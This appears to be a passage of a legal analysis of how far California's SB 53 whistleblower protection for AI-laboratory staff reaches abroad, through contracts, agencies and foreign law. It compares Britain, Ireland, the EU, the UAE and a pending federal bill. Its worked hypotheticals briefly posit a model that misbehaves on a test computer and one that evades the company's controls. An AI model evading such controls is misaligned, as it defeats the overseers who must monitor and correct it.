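This test applies to the Labor Code generally, including section 1107.1. A laboratory would struggle to prove that testing its own models is outside the usual course of its business. So a freelance red-teamer in San Francisco has a stronger claim to be an employee than LawAI suggests when it says full-time contractors on long engagements might qualify. But the Legislature exempted many professional services and business-to-business contracts, and the laboratory could argue that an exemption applies. A red-teamer in London would first have to show that section 2775 applies to work there, and she would face the same territorial presumption.

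An agency worker already has an employer, so the question is whether the laboratory is a second one. In *Jimenez v. U.S. Continental Marketing* (2019), a case under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, a temporary worker sued the company where an agency had placed her. The jury found that the company was not her employer, but the Court of Appeal reversed that finding because the company had exercised considerable control over her job. If a California court took the same approach to section 1107.1, a laboratory that directs an agency worker's tests every day and can end her placement would probably be her employer too.

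The staff of an independent evaluation firm are much less likely to count as employees of a frontier developer. The firm assigns their work, pays them and decides whether to keep them, while the laboratory only receives the results. If the laboratory cancels the firm's contract after the evaluators raise a warning, they may lose their jobs and have no claim under section 1107.1.

### Which companies have passed the threshold?

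OpenAI and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) are the two companies that can be clearly identified as frontier developers from public evidence at the end of 2026. LawAI listed the same two in January. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* likewise counts three models above the threshold, from developers like these two. LawAI did not class xAI as large, but if SpaceX now controls it, SpaceX's revenue also counts and should make xAI a large frontier developer.

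Anthropic is very probably a frontier developer as well. It announced on 19 December 2025 how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In the announcement, Anthropic describes itself as one of the developers the law is meant for and presents a compliance framework, which only large frontier developers must publish. But it gave no figure for the computing power it had used.

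The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that both published or updated safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. That does not prove they passed California's threshold, because the EU's strictest rules apply by default at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists both among the five largest frontier developers, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, but it measures the computing power available to each company, not the amount used to train one model. Both have probably passed the threshold given that capacity, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

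Other accounts are unreliable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims that no current model meets the threshold. If that were true, the law would cover only companies that had begun to train a model that would meet it.

These lists name laboratories, but section 1107.1 binds a legal person. A researcher in London who knows that her laboratory is on one of them still has to find out which company in the group trained the model. She could check which company ordered the training run and which one paid for the computing.

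An employee who wrongly believes that her company is a frontier developer could lose her claim. Section 1107.1 protects a reasonable but mistaken belief that a danger exists, but not a mistaken belief that the company is a frontier developer. Section 1102.5 may still protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had a duty under the transparency act and broke it.

The definition of a frontier developer may also change. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies meet it.

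## Can an employment contract or company policy extend the protection abroad?

Employment contracts usually name the law that governs them. If the secondee's contract names California law, he might assume that section 1107.1 still protects him in London. LawAI treats the contract as the test, reasoning that California's whistleblower law is part of the Labor Code and so governs only employees whose contracts are under California law.

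The California Supreme Court took a different approach to the Labor Code in *Sullivan*. Oracle had suggested using a rule from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, for deciding which state's law determines whether an employment contract is valid. The court said the rule was irrelevant because the right to overtime is "unaffected by contract". On that reasoning, a British researcher with an English contract can have California's protection if she moves to San Francisco for a year and a frontier developer employs her there.

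LawAI's statement fits *Daramola* better. In the opinion on FindLaw, the Ninth Circuit counted a clause choosing Canadian law among several features that placed the employment in Canada, but it did not say that a different clause would have changed the result.

### What a California-law clause does

A choice-of-law clause identifies the law a court should use to interpret a contract and decide whether someone has broken it. Courts disagree about whether it also makes statutes apply to work they would not otherwise cover.

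The most helpful precedent for an employee abroad is *Gravquick A/S v. Trimble Navigation International Limited* (2003). Gravquick, a Danish company, distributed satellite positioning equipment in Denmark for Trimble, a California manufacturer. The companies chose California law to govern their one-year agreement. Trimble's English subsidiary managed the agreement and decided not to renew it. Gravquick sued under the California Equipment Dealers Act, which requires a supplier to have cause and give 90 days' written notice before refusing renewal.

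Trimble argued that the act covered neither a decision made in England nor a dealer in Denmark. Judge Tashima, writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected both arguments. The parties had chosen California law for the whole agreement, including its termination, so applying the act to the decision made in England did not extend it beyond the state. A choice-of-law clause cannot override a geographical limit in the statute, but Tashima found no such limit. The original bill had defined dealers as those "in this state", but the Legislature deleted those words before passing it.

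The secondee could argue that his case is very similar, because he too has a contract with a California company and section 1107.1 has no express geographical limit. But SB 53's known drafts contain no deletion like the one that persuaded Tashima.

Eleven years later, two federal trial judges in San Francisco considered similar clauses in drivers' contracts. The first case was *Cotter v. Lyft, Inc.*, mentioned earlier, in which an argument about decisions at headquarters failed. According to the complaint, the two plaintiffs lived in California and had driven for Lyft there, but they also sued on behalf of Lyft drivers in other states. Lyft's contract with its drivers had a clause choosing California law. Chhabria (2014) gave two reasons why this did not help the out-of-state drivers. Their claims came from the wage laws, not the contract, so a clause about the contract did not govern those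 claims. And even if Lyft had intended to give out-of-state drivers a claim under those laws, a contract could not create a statutory claim that California did not provide.

The second judge, Edward Chen, changed his mind. In December 2013, he had allowed Uber drivers outside California to rely on a California-law clause, because he read *Gravquick* to mean that such a clause overcomes the presumption against extraterritoriality. In *O'Connor et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, Chen (2014) called this a "fundamental mis-reading". He reasoned that a limit courts presume should count as much as one the Legislature writes down, and that parties who adopt California law presumably adopt all of it, including the presumption.

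These decisions conflict less than they appear to, because they differ mainly in their starting point. Tashima looked for a clear sign that the Legislature wanted to protect only Californian dealers, and found none. Chhabria and Chen presumed a geographic limit and looked for a sign that the Legislature wanted to go beyond it. *Sullivan*, which the California Supreme Court decided after Tashima's decision and before theirs, supports their starting point. In 2013, Massachusetts's highest court relied on *Gravquick* to apply a state employment law outside Massachusetts through a choice-of-law clause. Chen distinguished that decision because Massachusetts, unlike California, has no presumption against applying its statutes to conduct elsewhere in the United States.

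A plain California-law clause would therefore probably not extend section 1107.1 to London. But these federal rulings do not bind state appellate courts, and the secondee could point out that the two driver cases concerned pay, tips and expenses. Chhabria relied partly on wage provisions that refer to employees "in this state". SB 53's whistleblower chapter contains no such reference, and *Ward* requires a separate analysis of each statute.

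The clause fits section 1107.1's ban on silencing agreements better than the rest of the section. Chhabria's first reason was that the wage laws operate independently of any contract, but the ban regulates contracts directly, as the Equipment Dealers Act does. *Gravquick* is therefore a closer precedent for the ban than for a worker's dismissal.

Even if the clause does not extend the statute, it can help the secondee in other ways:

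- It removes the foreign governing law that weighed against Daramola.
- It weakens a constitutional objection. Tashima held that the dealers act did not directly regulate foreign commerce in his case, because it applied through a contract with a Californian company that the parties had placed under California law.
- If a court finds that section 1107.1 covers the dismissal because managers in San Francisco ordered it, the clause gives the court a reason to prefer California law to British law.

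### Clauses that choose foreign law or a foreign court

Suppose the company asks the secondee to sign an assignment letter before he leaves for London. The letter is governed by English law and gives English courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

The choice of English law does not by itself waive section 1107.1. Chhabria took his distinction between statutory and contractual claims from *Narayan v. EGL* (2010), in which drivers in California had signed contracts choosing Texas law. The Ninth Circuit let them sue under California's Labor Code anyway, because their claims did not arise from the contracts. The distinction therefore protects staff in California from a foreign-law clause, although it also makes a California-law clause weak for staff abroad. The letter would still hurt the secondee indirectly, because under *Daramola* it would be one more reason to treat his employment as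 British.

Section 925 of the Labor Code also protects some employees whose contracts were made, changed or extended since the start of 2017. An employer may not require someone who "primarily resides and works in California", as a condition of employment, to take a claim that arises in California to a court or arbitrator elsewhere, or to give up the protection of California law in a dispute that arises in the state. The employee can cancel such a clause, have the dispute heard in California under California law, and recover attorney's fees for enforcing the right. The section does not help an employee whose own lawyer negotiated the clause.

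The traveller clearly qualifies under section 925. The secondee has an argument if he signed the letter while he still lived and worked in San Francisco, because the section restricts what an employer may require of someone living and working there. He would also have to show that his claim arose in California, which depends on the disputed question of where a retaliatory dismissal happens. If he signed after a year in London, he probably would not qualify. The divided worker's status is doubtful, even if he lives in San Francisco, because he spends only 40% of his time there. The local hire has no argument under the section.

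Without section 925, the choice of an English court is a bigger problem than the choice of English law. California courts usually enforce a clause that gives another court exclusive power, unless the employee shows that it is unreasonable. If the claim involves a California right that employees cannot waive, the company has the burden instead. In *Verdugo v. Alliantgroup* (2015), the Court of Appeal refused to send a California employee's wage claims to Texas because the company had not shown that a Texas court would apply California law.

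A company may try to meet this burden by promising that the other court can apply California law. Two manufacturers whose contracts sent disputes to Indiana did so in the consumer cases behind *Wonacott v. Thor Motor Coach Inc* (2026). The trial courts accepted the promise and paused the California cases, and the buyers appealed. The promise would be less convincing for an English employment tribunal than for an Indiana court, because the tribunal hears claims that Parliament has assigned to it, and claims under section 1107.1 are not among them.

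Section 925 may not cover share agreements. Proskauer's *Olinick v. BMG Entertainment* describes the case of Frank Martinez, a California resident who sued his former employer, Intershop, and its German parent over an agreement to exchange stock options. The agreement chose German law and the courts of Hamburg. The trial court refused to pause his case, but the Court of Appeal enforced the Hamburg clause in 2002. Section 925 was enacted later, but it covers only terms required as a condition of employment, and a company could argue that employees are free to decline shares.

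Even without any clause, the company can ask a California court to let an English court hear the case instead, as the heart-valve maker did in *Stangvik*. The California court would consider where the witnesses are and whether the English courts offer an adequate remedy. If the secondee is still a California resident, the court would ordinarily pause his case instead of dismissing it, so that he could return if the English case could not proceed. It could more easily dismiss the local hire's case. Evidence that San Francisco managers made the decision would help both employees oppose the company's request, because it would show that important witnesses are in California.

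### Arbitration

An arbitration agreement changes who decides the claim without removing the right. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce such agreements in employment contracts, and SB 53 cannot override it. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the California Supreme Court set conditions for arbitrating statutory rights that employees cannot waive. The arbitrator must be neutral, allow enough exchange of evidence, be able to award whatever a court could, and give a written decision. The employer must pay the costs unique to arbitration.

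The main danger of arbitration for an employee abroad is that the arbitrator may wrongly decide whether the protection applies there. Courts rarely correct an arbitrator's legal errors, though they will correct some that deny an employee a hearing on an unwaivable right. Section 925 lets a qualifying employee refuse to arbitrate in London, but not in San Francisco. An employee who must arbitrate can still ask a California court for a temporary injunction if the award would otherwise come too late to be effective.

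### What the laboratories promise their staff

A whistleblowing policy can cover more people than the statute, since a company is free to promise protection to its staff anywhere. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and protection from retaliation for using it. xAI stated in its August 2025 risk management framework that employees had whistleblower protections when they warned government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, address their codes of conduct to their subsidiaries' employees as well as their own, and both codes forbid retaliation. Companies revise these documents, so an employee abroad should keep a copy of the version in force when she reports.

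None of these promises makes section 1107.1 apply in London. To enforce one, an employee would have to show that the policy is a binding contract or part of one. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court accepted that personnel policies can become terms of employment if the employer's conduct shows it meant them to. But employers often include a disclaimer, and a signed agreement that either side may end the job at any time generally defeats an implied promise to the contrary. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the same court allowed an employer to withdraw a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice.

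The secondee could make this argument under California law if that law governs his contract. The local hire would have to make it under English law, where a judge would ask whether the policy is part of her contract or only guidance. If the parent published the policy but the subsidiary employs her, the subsidiary may deny making the promise, and the parent may deny having a contract with her.

SB 53 provides another way to enforce a company's promises. A large frontier developer must follow its published framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the company promises in that framework to protect all staff from retaliation, dismissing a whistleblower in London could break the promise and so violate the transparency act. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million without proving that section 1107.1 covers the employee. The company would argue that a promise about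 personnel is not part of managing catastrophic risk, and a court might agree. The employee could not sue for the penalty herself, but the threat of one may make the promise protect her better than an internal policy would.

### Writing the protection into the contract

The parties cannot extend a statute by agreement, but they can agree to do what it requires. Chhabria gave the example of a promise to pay drivers an amount equal to California's minimum wage, which would be enforceable as a contract wherever they worked. The same technique would work for whistleblowers, and the wording matters:

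| Clause | Secondee | Local hire |
|---|---|---|
| "California law governs this agreement." | Probably does not extend section 1107.1, but makes his employment look more Californian | Removes one of the foreign features that counted in *Daramola* and leaves the others |
| "Section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code applies to the employee in every country." | A court may refuse a statutory claim but might enforce the clause as a promise | The same, with the added doubt that her employer may not be a frontier developer |
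| "The company will not penalise the employee for a report that section 1107.1 would protect if she worked in San Francisco." | Gives him a contract claim that does not depend on the statute's reach | Gives her a contract claim against whichever company signed |
| "English law governs this agreement, and only English courts may hear disputes." | Weakens his Californian claim and may move it to London | Changes little, since she probably has such a clause already |

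The third clause is the most useful, though a careful lawyer would add to it. A fuller version might read:

> The company and its parent will not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise the employee, in any country, for a report that section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code would protect if the employee worked in San Francisco. This promise also covers the same report made to a public authority responsible for AI safety in the country where the employee works. If the employee shows that a report contributed to a penalty, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. The company will pay the employee's legal costs if the employee succeeds. This clause adds to the employee's rights under local law, and the company may not withdraw it without the employee's written consent.

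The phrase "in any country" removes the dispute over territory, and the words "would protect if" mean the employee need not show that a California statute applies in London. The second sentence covers reports to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which section 1107.1 omits. The third uses the statute's burden of proof, although a judge might hesitate to let private parties set the standard of evidence. The parent company must sign the contract to be bound by its promise. Its signature matters most to a local hire, who could then sue the Californian company directly without having to prove that it was her employer.

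A contract claim is still weaker than the statutory one. California does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract, and its courts will not normally order an employer to keep someone in a job based on a contract alone, whereas SB 53 provides for a temporary injunction. The clause could therefore get a worker money after a dismissal but would be unlikely to prevent one. The secondee can ask for the clause more easily than the local hire because he can negotiate before he agrees to leave San Francisco.

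## What law protects laboratory staff abroad if California's does not?

An employee abroad who cannot use California's law, and whose contract does not include the same protections, must rely on the law where she works. The law in London and Dublin protects her better than she might expect, and it covers warnings about dangers that break no law more broadly than section 1107.1 does. In Abu Dhabi she would have almost no protection.

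Foreign law also bears on whether SB 53 protects staff abroad. In *Ward*, Kruger rejected United's proposed test partly because it could leave truck drivers and flight crews without any state's protection. A researcher could make a similar argument from a country with no useful whistleblower law, but not from London. A court that reaches governmental interest analysis also has to know what the other country's law provides.

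### What British law protects

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblowing rules to Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996. The rules apply in every industry and protect employees, agency staff, and many freelancers who do the work personally. A red-teamer who works at a laboratory through a London agency could therefore have a claim without proving that she is the laboratory's employee.

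To be protected in Britain, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a listed kind of wrongdoing or danger. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, dangers to any individual's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. Sayidali and colleagues describe a gap in American law that left staff unprotected when the risks they feared were still legal. That gap is much smaller in Britain, where a danger to one person is enough, far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

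But the danger must be likely. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a feared breach of employment law, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A laboratory could argue that a model that misbehaved on a sealed test computer endangered nobody. The researcher would answer that she needs only a reasonable belief, and that the danger comes from releasing a model whose monitoring doesn't work. Her report should therefore explain who could be hurt and how.

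Under the act, it makes no difference where a breach of the law happened or which country's law the company broke. If the local hire told her manager that the parent had hidden an incident from California's Office of Emergency Services, British law would protect the report. It would also protect a report of a breach of the EU's AI Act, which section 1102.5 usually would not.

The rules on recipients are stricter. Telling the employer is easiest, because the worker needs only the reasonable belief already described. Parliament has also authorised a list of regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive, to receive reports in their own fields. The AI Security Institute does not appear to be on the list, and the California Attorney General is not. To be protected when reporting to either, a worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal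 gain, and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. She must also have told her employer or a listed regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The act relaxes this last requirement for exceptionally serious matters, and a catastrophic danger might well qualify.

So the letter to the Attorney General that brings the example employees under section 1107.1 is a riskier way to get British protection. The local hire would be safer telling her London manager first.

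A dismissal is automatically unfair if the report was the main reason for it. The employee needs no minimum length of service, and the law sets no upper limit on compensation. If she applies within seven days of losing her job and her claim looks likely to succeed, a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying her until the hearing. Any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected report is void.

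Two British decisions would help a whistleblower whose dismissal was ordered from San Francisco. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager hid his real motive behind invented complaints about an employee's performance, and a colleague who didn't know this dismissed the employee. The UK Supreme Court treated the hidden motive as the reason for the dismissal. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of more than £1.7 million against two directors personally, because they had brought about a whistleblower's dismissal. A vice-president in San Francisco might also be personally liable, though the Court of Appeal has required the relationship between the whistleblower and the colleague she sues to have a sufficient connection to Britain.

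### Lawson v Serco

British judges have already faced the problem that SB 53 creates. In 1999, Parliament repealed the section of the Employment Rights Act on work abroad and did not replace it. The Act then set no geographical limit on the right not to be unfairly dismissed, so in *Lawson v Serco* (2006) the House of Lords had to decide how far that right extended.

Lord Hoffmann inferred one from what Parliament must have intended, and he distinguished three situations:

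- An employee who is working in Britain at the time of the dismissal has the right, unless the work is only a casual visit.
- An employee who travels constantly, such as a pilot, has it if his base is in Britain.
- An employee who lives and works abroad has it only exceptionally.

Stephen Lawson was a security supervisor for a British company on Ascension Island, and another claimant worked with young people at British military bases in Germany. Both won because they worked for British employers in what amounted to British enclaves. A pilot for a Hong Kong company won because his base was at Heathrow.

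The secondee and the local hire both work in London, so they are standard cases. The act also disregards the law that governs the contract, so the secondee would keep his British rights even if his contract had a California-law clause. The local hire has the simplest claim in Britain, despite having the weakest of the four in California.

The secondee could also cite *Lawson* in California as an example of how a court might read an employment statute that doesn't state its territorial reach. Hoffmann did not think it enough that an employer had recruited someone in Britain. But he would protect an employee whom a British employer had posted abroad for the purposes of a business carried on in Britain, such as a newspaper's foreign correspondent. Applied in California, that rule would protect the secondee if he tests models for the San Francisco safety team, but probably not if he works for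 a separate business that the company runs in London. In *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012), the UK Supreme Court put the test more generally. It allowed a claim by a man who lived in England and worked alternate months in Libya, because his employment had a sufficiently strong connection with Britain and its employment law.

A California court need not defer to these decisions, and Hoffmann's approach to expatriates is more flexible than *Ward*'s count of working time. A later ruling, *Smania v Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), would also help the company. An Italian banker in Singapore argued that whistleblowing law should reach further than ordinary dismissal law because it serves the public, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal refused to give it a wider reach. Staff abroad would make the same argument about SB 53's purpose.

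### Dublin and the EU's AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, public health and data protection. It protects contractors, job applicants and suppliers' staff as well as employees. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. If they then suffer a detriment, the employer must prove that it had another justification.

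From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the postponement appears not to affect Article 87. The European Commission opened an anonymous reporting tool at its AI Office in November 2025, so for some months people could submit reports about the AI Act before the directive protected them for doing so.

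The directive on its own does little for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, though it does cover breaches that are very likely to occur and conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. A researcher who reasonably believes that her company will release a model without taking these steps, and reports it, is therefore reporting a likely breach.

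Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, which the Irish parliament amended in 2022 to carry out the directive, goes further. It also covers danger to the health or safety of any individual, wherever it arises. But it excludes matters that it is the worker's or her employer's job to detect, unless they involve an act or omission by the employer. A company could cite this exclusion against a safety researcher, since her job is to find dangerous behaviour. She could reply that the employer built the model and decides whether to keep running it, so its own acts are part of the danger. That reply seems strong, but it would help if her report described what the company did or failed to do.

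In Ireland, an employee dismissed for making a protected report can recover up to five years' pay. She can also ask a court for interim relief, normally within 21 days of the dismissal.

### Abu Dhabi

OpenAI's planned Stargate cluster is in the United Arab Emirates, where the federal labour law is Federal Decree-Law No. 33 of 2021. It makes it unlawful to dismiss a worker for filing a serious complaint with the labour ministry or bringing a well-founded claim against the employer. Compensation cannot exceed three months' pay. The law does not similarly protect a researcher dismissed for warning her manager about a model. She would be entitled to notice and any final payments she had earned, but she would have no right to get her job back.

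Other Emirati protections are narrow too. A 2020 federal law protects witnesses and informants in criminal cases, which does not help when nobody has committed a crime. The Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own employment law, has had whistleblower regulations since 2024, but they are aimed at financial crime and breaches of the zone's rules. The criminal code punishes people who reveal secrets entrusted to them through their work. An internal report should not violate it, but a report to a foreign authority might. Most foreign staff also hold residence permits that depend on their jobs.

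It therefore matters whether an employee can rely on another country's law. If the British subsidiary sends the local hire from London to Abu Dhabi for a year to test a model for its London team, she has a good argument under *Lawson* that British law still protects her. A researcher the company recruited in Abu Dhabi does not have that argument.

### The federal bill

A federal statute could fill some of these gaps, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025 with six sponsors from both parties, and Legal 500 still described it as pending in November. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft was later split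 into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The Senate bill would probably not help staff abroad even if it passed, because its text does not mention work outside the United States. It binds any person engaged in commerce who pays someone for work, and it uses the definition of commerce in a 1947 labour statute. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil*, similarly general language was not enough to apply the federal discrimination law abroad. Congress responded in 1991 by expressly protecting American citizens who work abroad for American companies, or for foreign companies that American ones control. A court would notice that the AI bill has no such clause. The bill also bans discrimination in the terms and conditions of employment, so a court following *Daramola* would look at where the employment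 was located.

Within the United States, the bill is in some ways stronger than SB 53. It protects independent contractors and provides double back pay. Workers keep these rights whatever contract they sign, including an agreement to arbitrate before seeking relief. The bill's definition of an employer might also simplify cases involving corporate groups, because a parent company that pays a subsidiary's researcher in shares for work she does for the parent could count as her employer.

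But the bill has a weakness that matters most when no law has been broken. It protects a report of danger only if the report concerns a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that the employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic. The objection is strongest for the first person to notice a problem, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond. The bill's reasonable-belief standard reduces this difficulty but does not remove it.

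The only legal violations the bill covers are those of federal law, so a report that a laboratory had broken SB 53 would not qualify unless it also met the test for dangers. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends that the bill also cover reports that an employer ignored its own safety protocols. California law already comes close to this for large frontier developers, because it requires them to follow their published frameworks.

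### One report in four cities

Suppose a safety researcher employed directly by a frontier developer finds on Monday that a model has evaded the company's controls. She tells her manager on Tuesday, and the company dismisses her on Friday. The company has broken no law, because it still has time to report the incident to the California authorities. The table shows what she could claim if she lived and worked in each city.

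| City | Is the report protected? | What links it to the dismissal? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger meets the catastrophic-risk threshold | The report contributed to the dismissal; the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway | Damages, a temporary injunction, legal fees |
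| London | Yes, if she reasonably believes that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered | The report was the main reason | Compensation with no upper limit; continued pay until the hearing if she applies within seven days |
| Dublin | Yes, on a similar test, if the company's own acts are part of the danger | The report was the main reason, and an employer ordinarily has to justify a dismissal | Up to five years' pay; interim relief |
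| Abu Dhabi | No, outside narrow exceptions | Not relevant | Notice and final pay |

In San Francisco, whether she has a claim depends on her role as well as the danger. An engineer outside the safety teams who noticed the same behaviour and told the same manager would probably have no claim there under either section, because the company had not broken the law. Her role would not matter in London or Dublin.

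If the danger is plausible but smaller, such as a model that might cause the deaths of ten people, the San Francisco researcher also loses and the other two keep their claims. If her report does qualify, however, California makes the dismissal much easier to challenge. A company in London could admit that a researcher's report played some part in her dismissal and still defeat her unfair dismissal claim by showing that the main reason was something else.

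### Choosing between California and Britain

The secondee could have a British claim regardless of what happens in California. If he also sues in California and persuades the court that section 1107.1 covers him, perhaps because a vice-president in San Francisco ordered his dismissal, the company would ask the court to apply British law instead.

On the facts above, California and British law differ most in how closely the report must be linked to the dismissal. If the evidence shows that the report was the only reason, both laws protect the employee, and the choice between them matters little except for remedies. It matters more if the company had mixed motives. Suppose it dismissed him mainly because of a reorganisation, but would not have chosen him without the report. He could win under California's section 1107.1 and lose his unfair dismissal claim in Britain.

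A court could reasonably find a true conflict, meaning that California and Britain each have an interest in applying their own law. California has an interest in stopping the managers of a Californian company from punishing warnings about its models. Britain has an interest in protecting people who work there, which California's rule would not undermine. But the company would say that British law also protects employers, by not making them justify a dismissal in which a report played a minor part. Unlike the interest in light regulation that Oracle attributed to Colorado and Arizona in *Sullivan*, this is a real policy, because it concerns a workplace on Britain's own territory.

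On the question of whose interest would suffer more, the secondee's best precedent is *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). Brokers in Georgia had recorded calls with clients in California, which Georgia law allowed and California law did not. The California Supreme Court applied California law, partly because a company that followed the stricter rule would not break the looser one. A laboratory could likewise obey both laws. However, the court refused damages for past calls because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia law. A laboratory would ask for the same leniency in the first case about a foreign posting.

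The company would rely on *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), in which a California resident fell ill decades after his exposure to asbestos in Oklahoma, where a statute barred his claim. The court applied Oklahoma law because a state has a predominant interest in conduct within its borders and businesses there need a rule they can rely on. That reasoning strongly supports the company if London managers decided to dismiss the secondee. If the decision came from San Francisco, *McCann* supports him as much as the company, because the conduct that California seeks to prevent happened in California. His argument would then be stronger than the company's, though the protection available under British law weakens it, since California's policy would suffer less if he had to rely on an adequate remedy elsewhere.

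Losing at this stage could end the California case in practice. Employment tribunals hear unfair dismissal claims under the British act, so a California judge who chose British law would probably leave him to bring his claim in London. The tribunal's time limit is short, traditionally three months. Parliament has legislated to lengthen it, so he should check which limit applies to his dismissal. He should file with the tribunal without waiting for the California court to decide.

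The comparison favours Britain more strongly for the local hire, who works in London for a British company and has a straightforward British claim. Even a court that found California's statute applicable would have trouble identifying what California would lose if a London tribunal decided her case.

If the company had posted the secondee to Abu Dhabi instead, the third step would look different. Emirati law would leave him with only notice pay, so applying it would completely defeat California's policy in his case. The United Arab Emirates could claim an interest in keeping dismissal cheap, but *Kearney* suggests that this interest suffers little when a Californian company has to obey a stricter rule about its own managers' decisions. This matters only if he first shows that section 1107.1 covers him. The court's concern in *Ward* for workers without a home state's law may help a little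 there. But Kruger was discussing people who work mostly in no single place, and an employee who spends two years in Abu Dhabi does have a main place of work, even though its law offers him very little.
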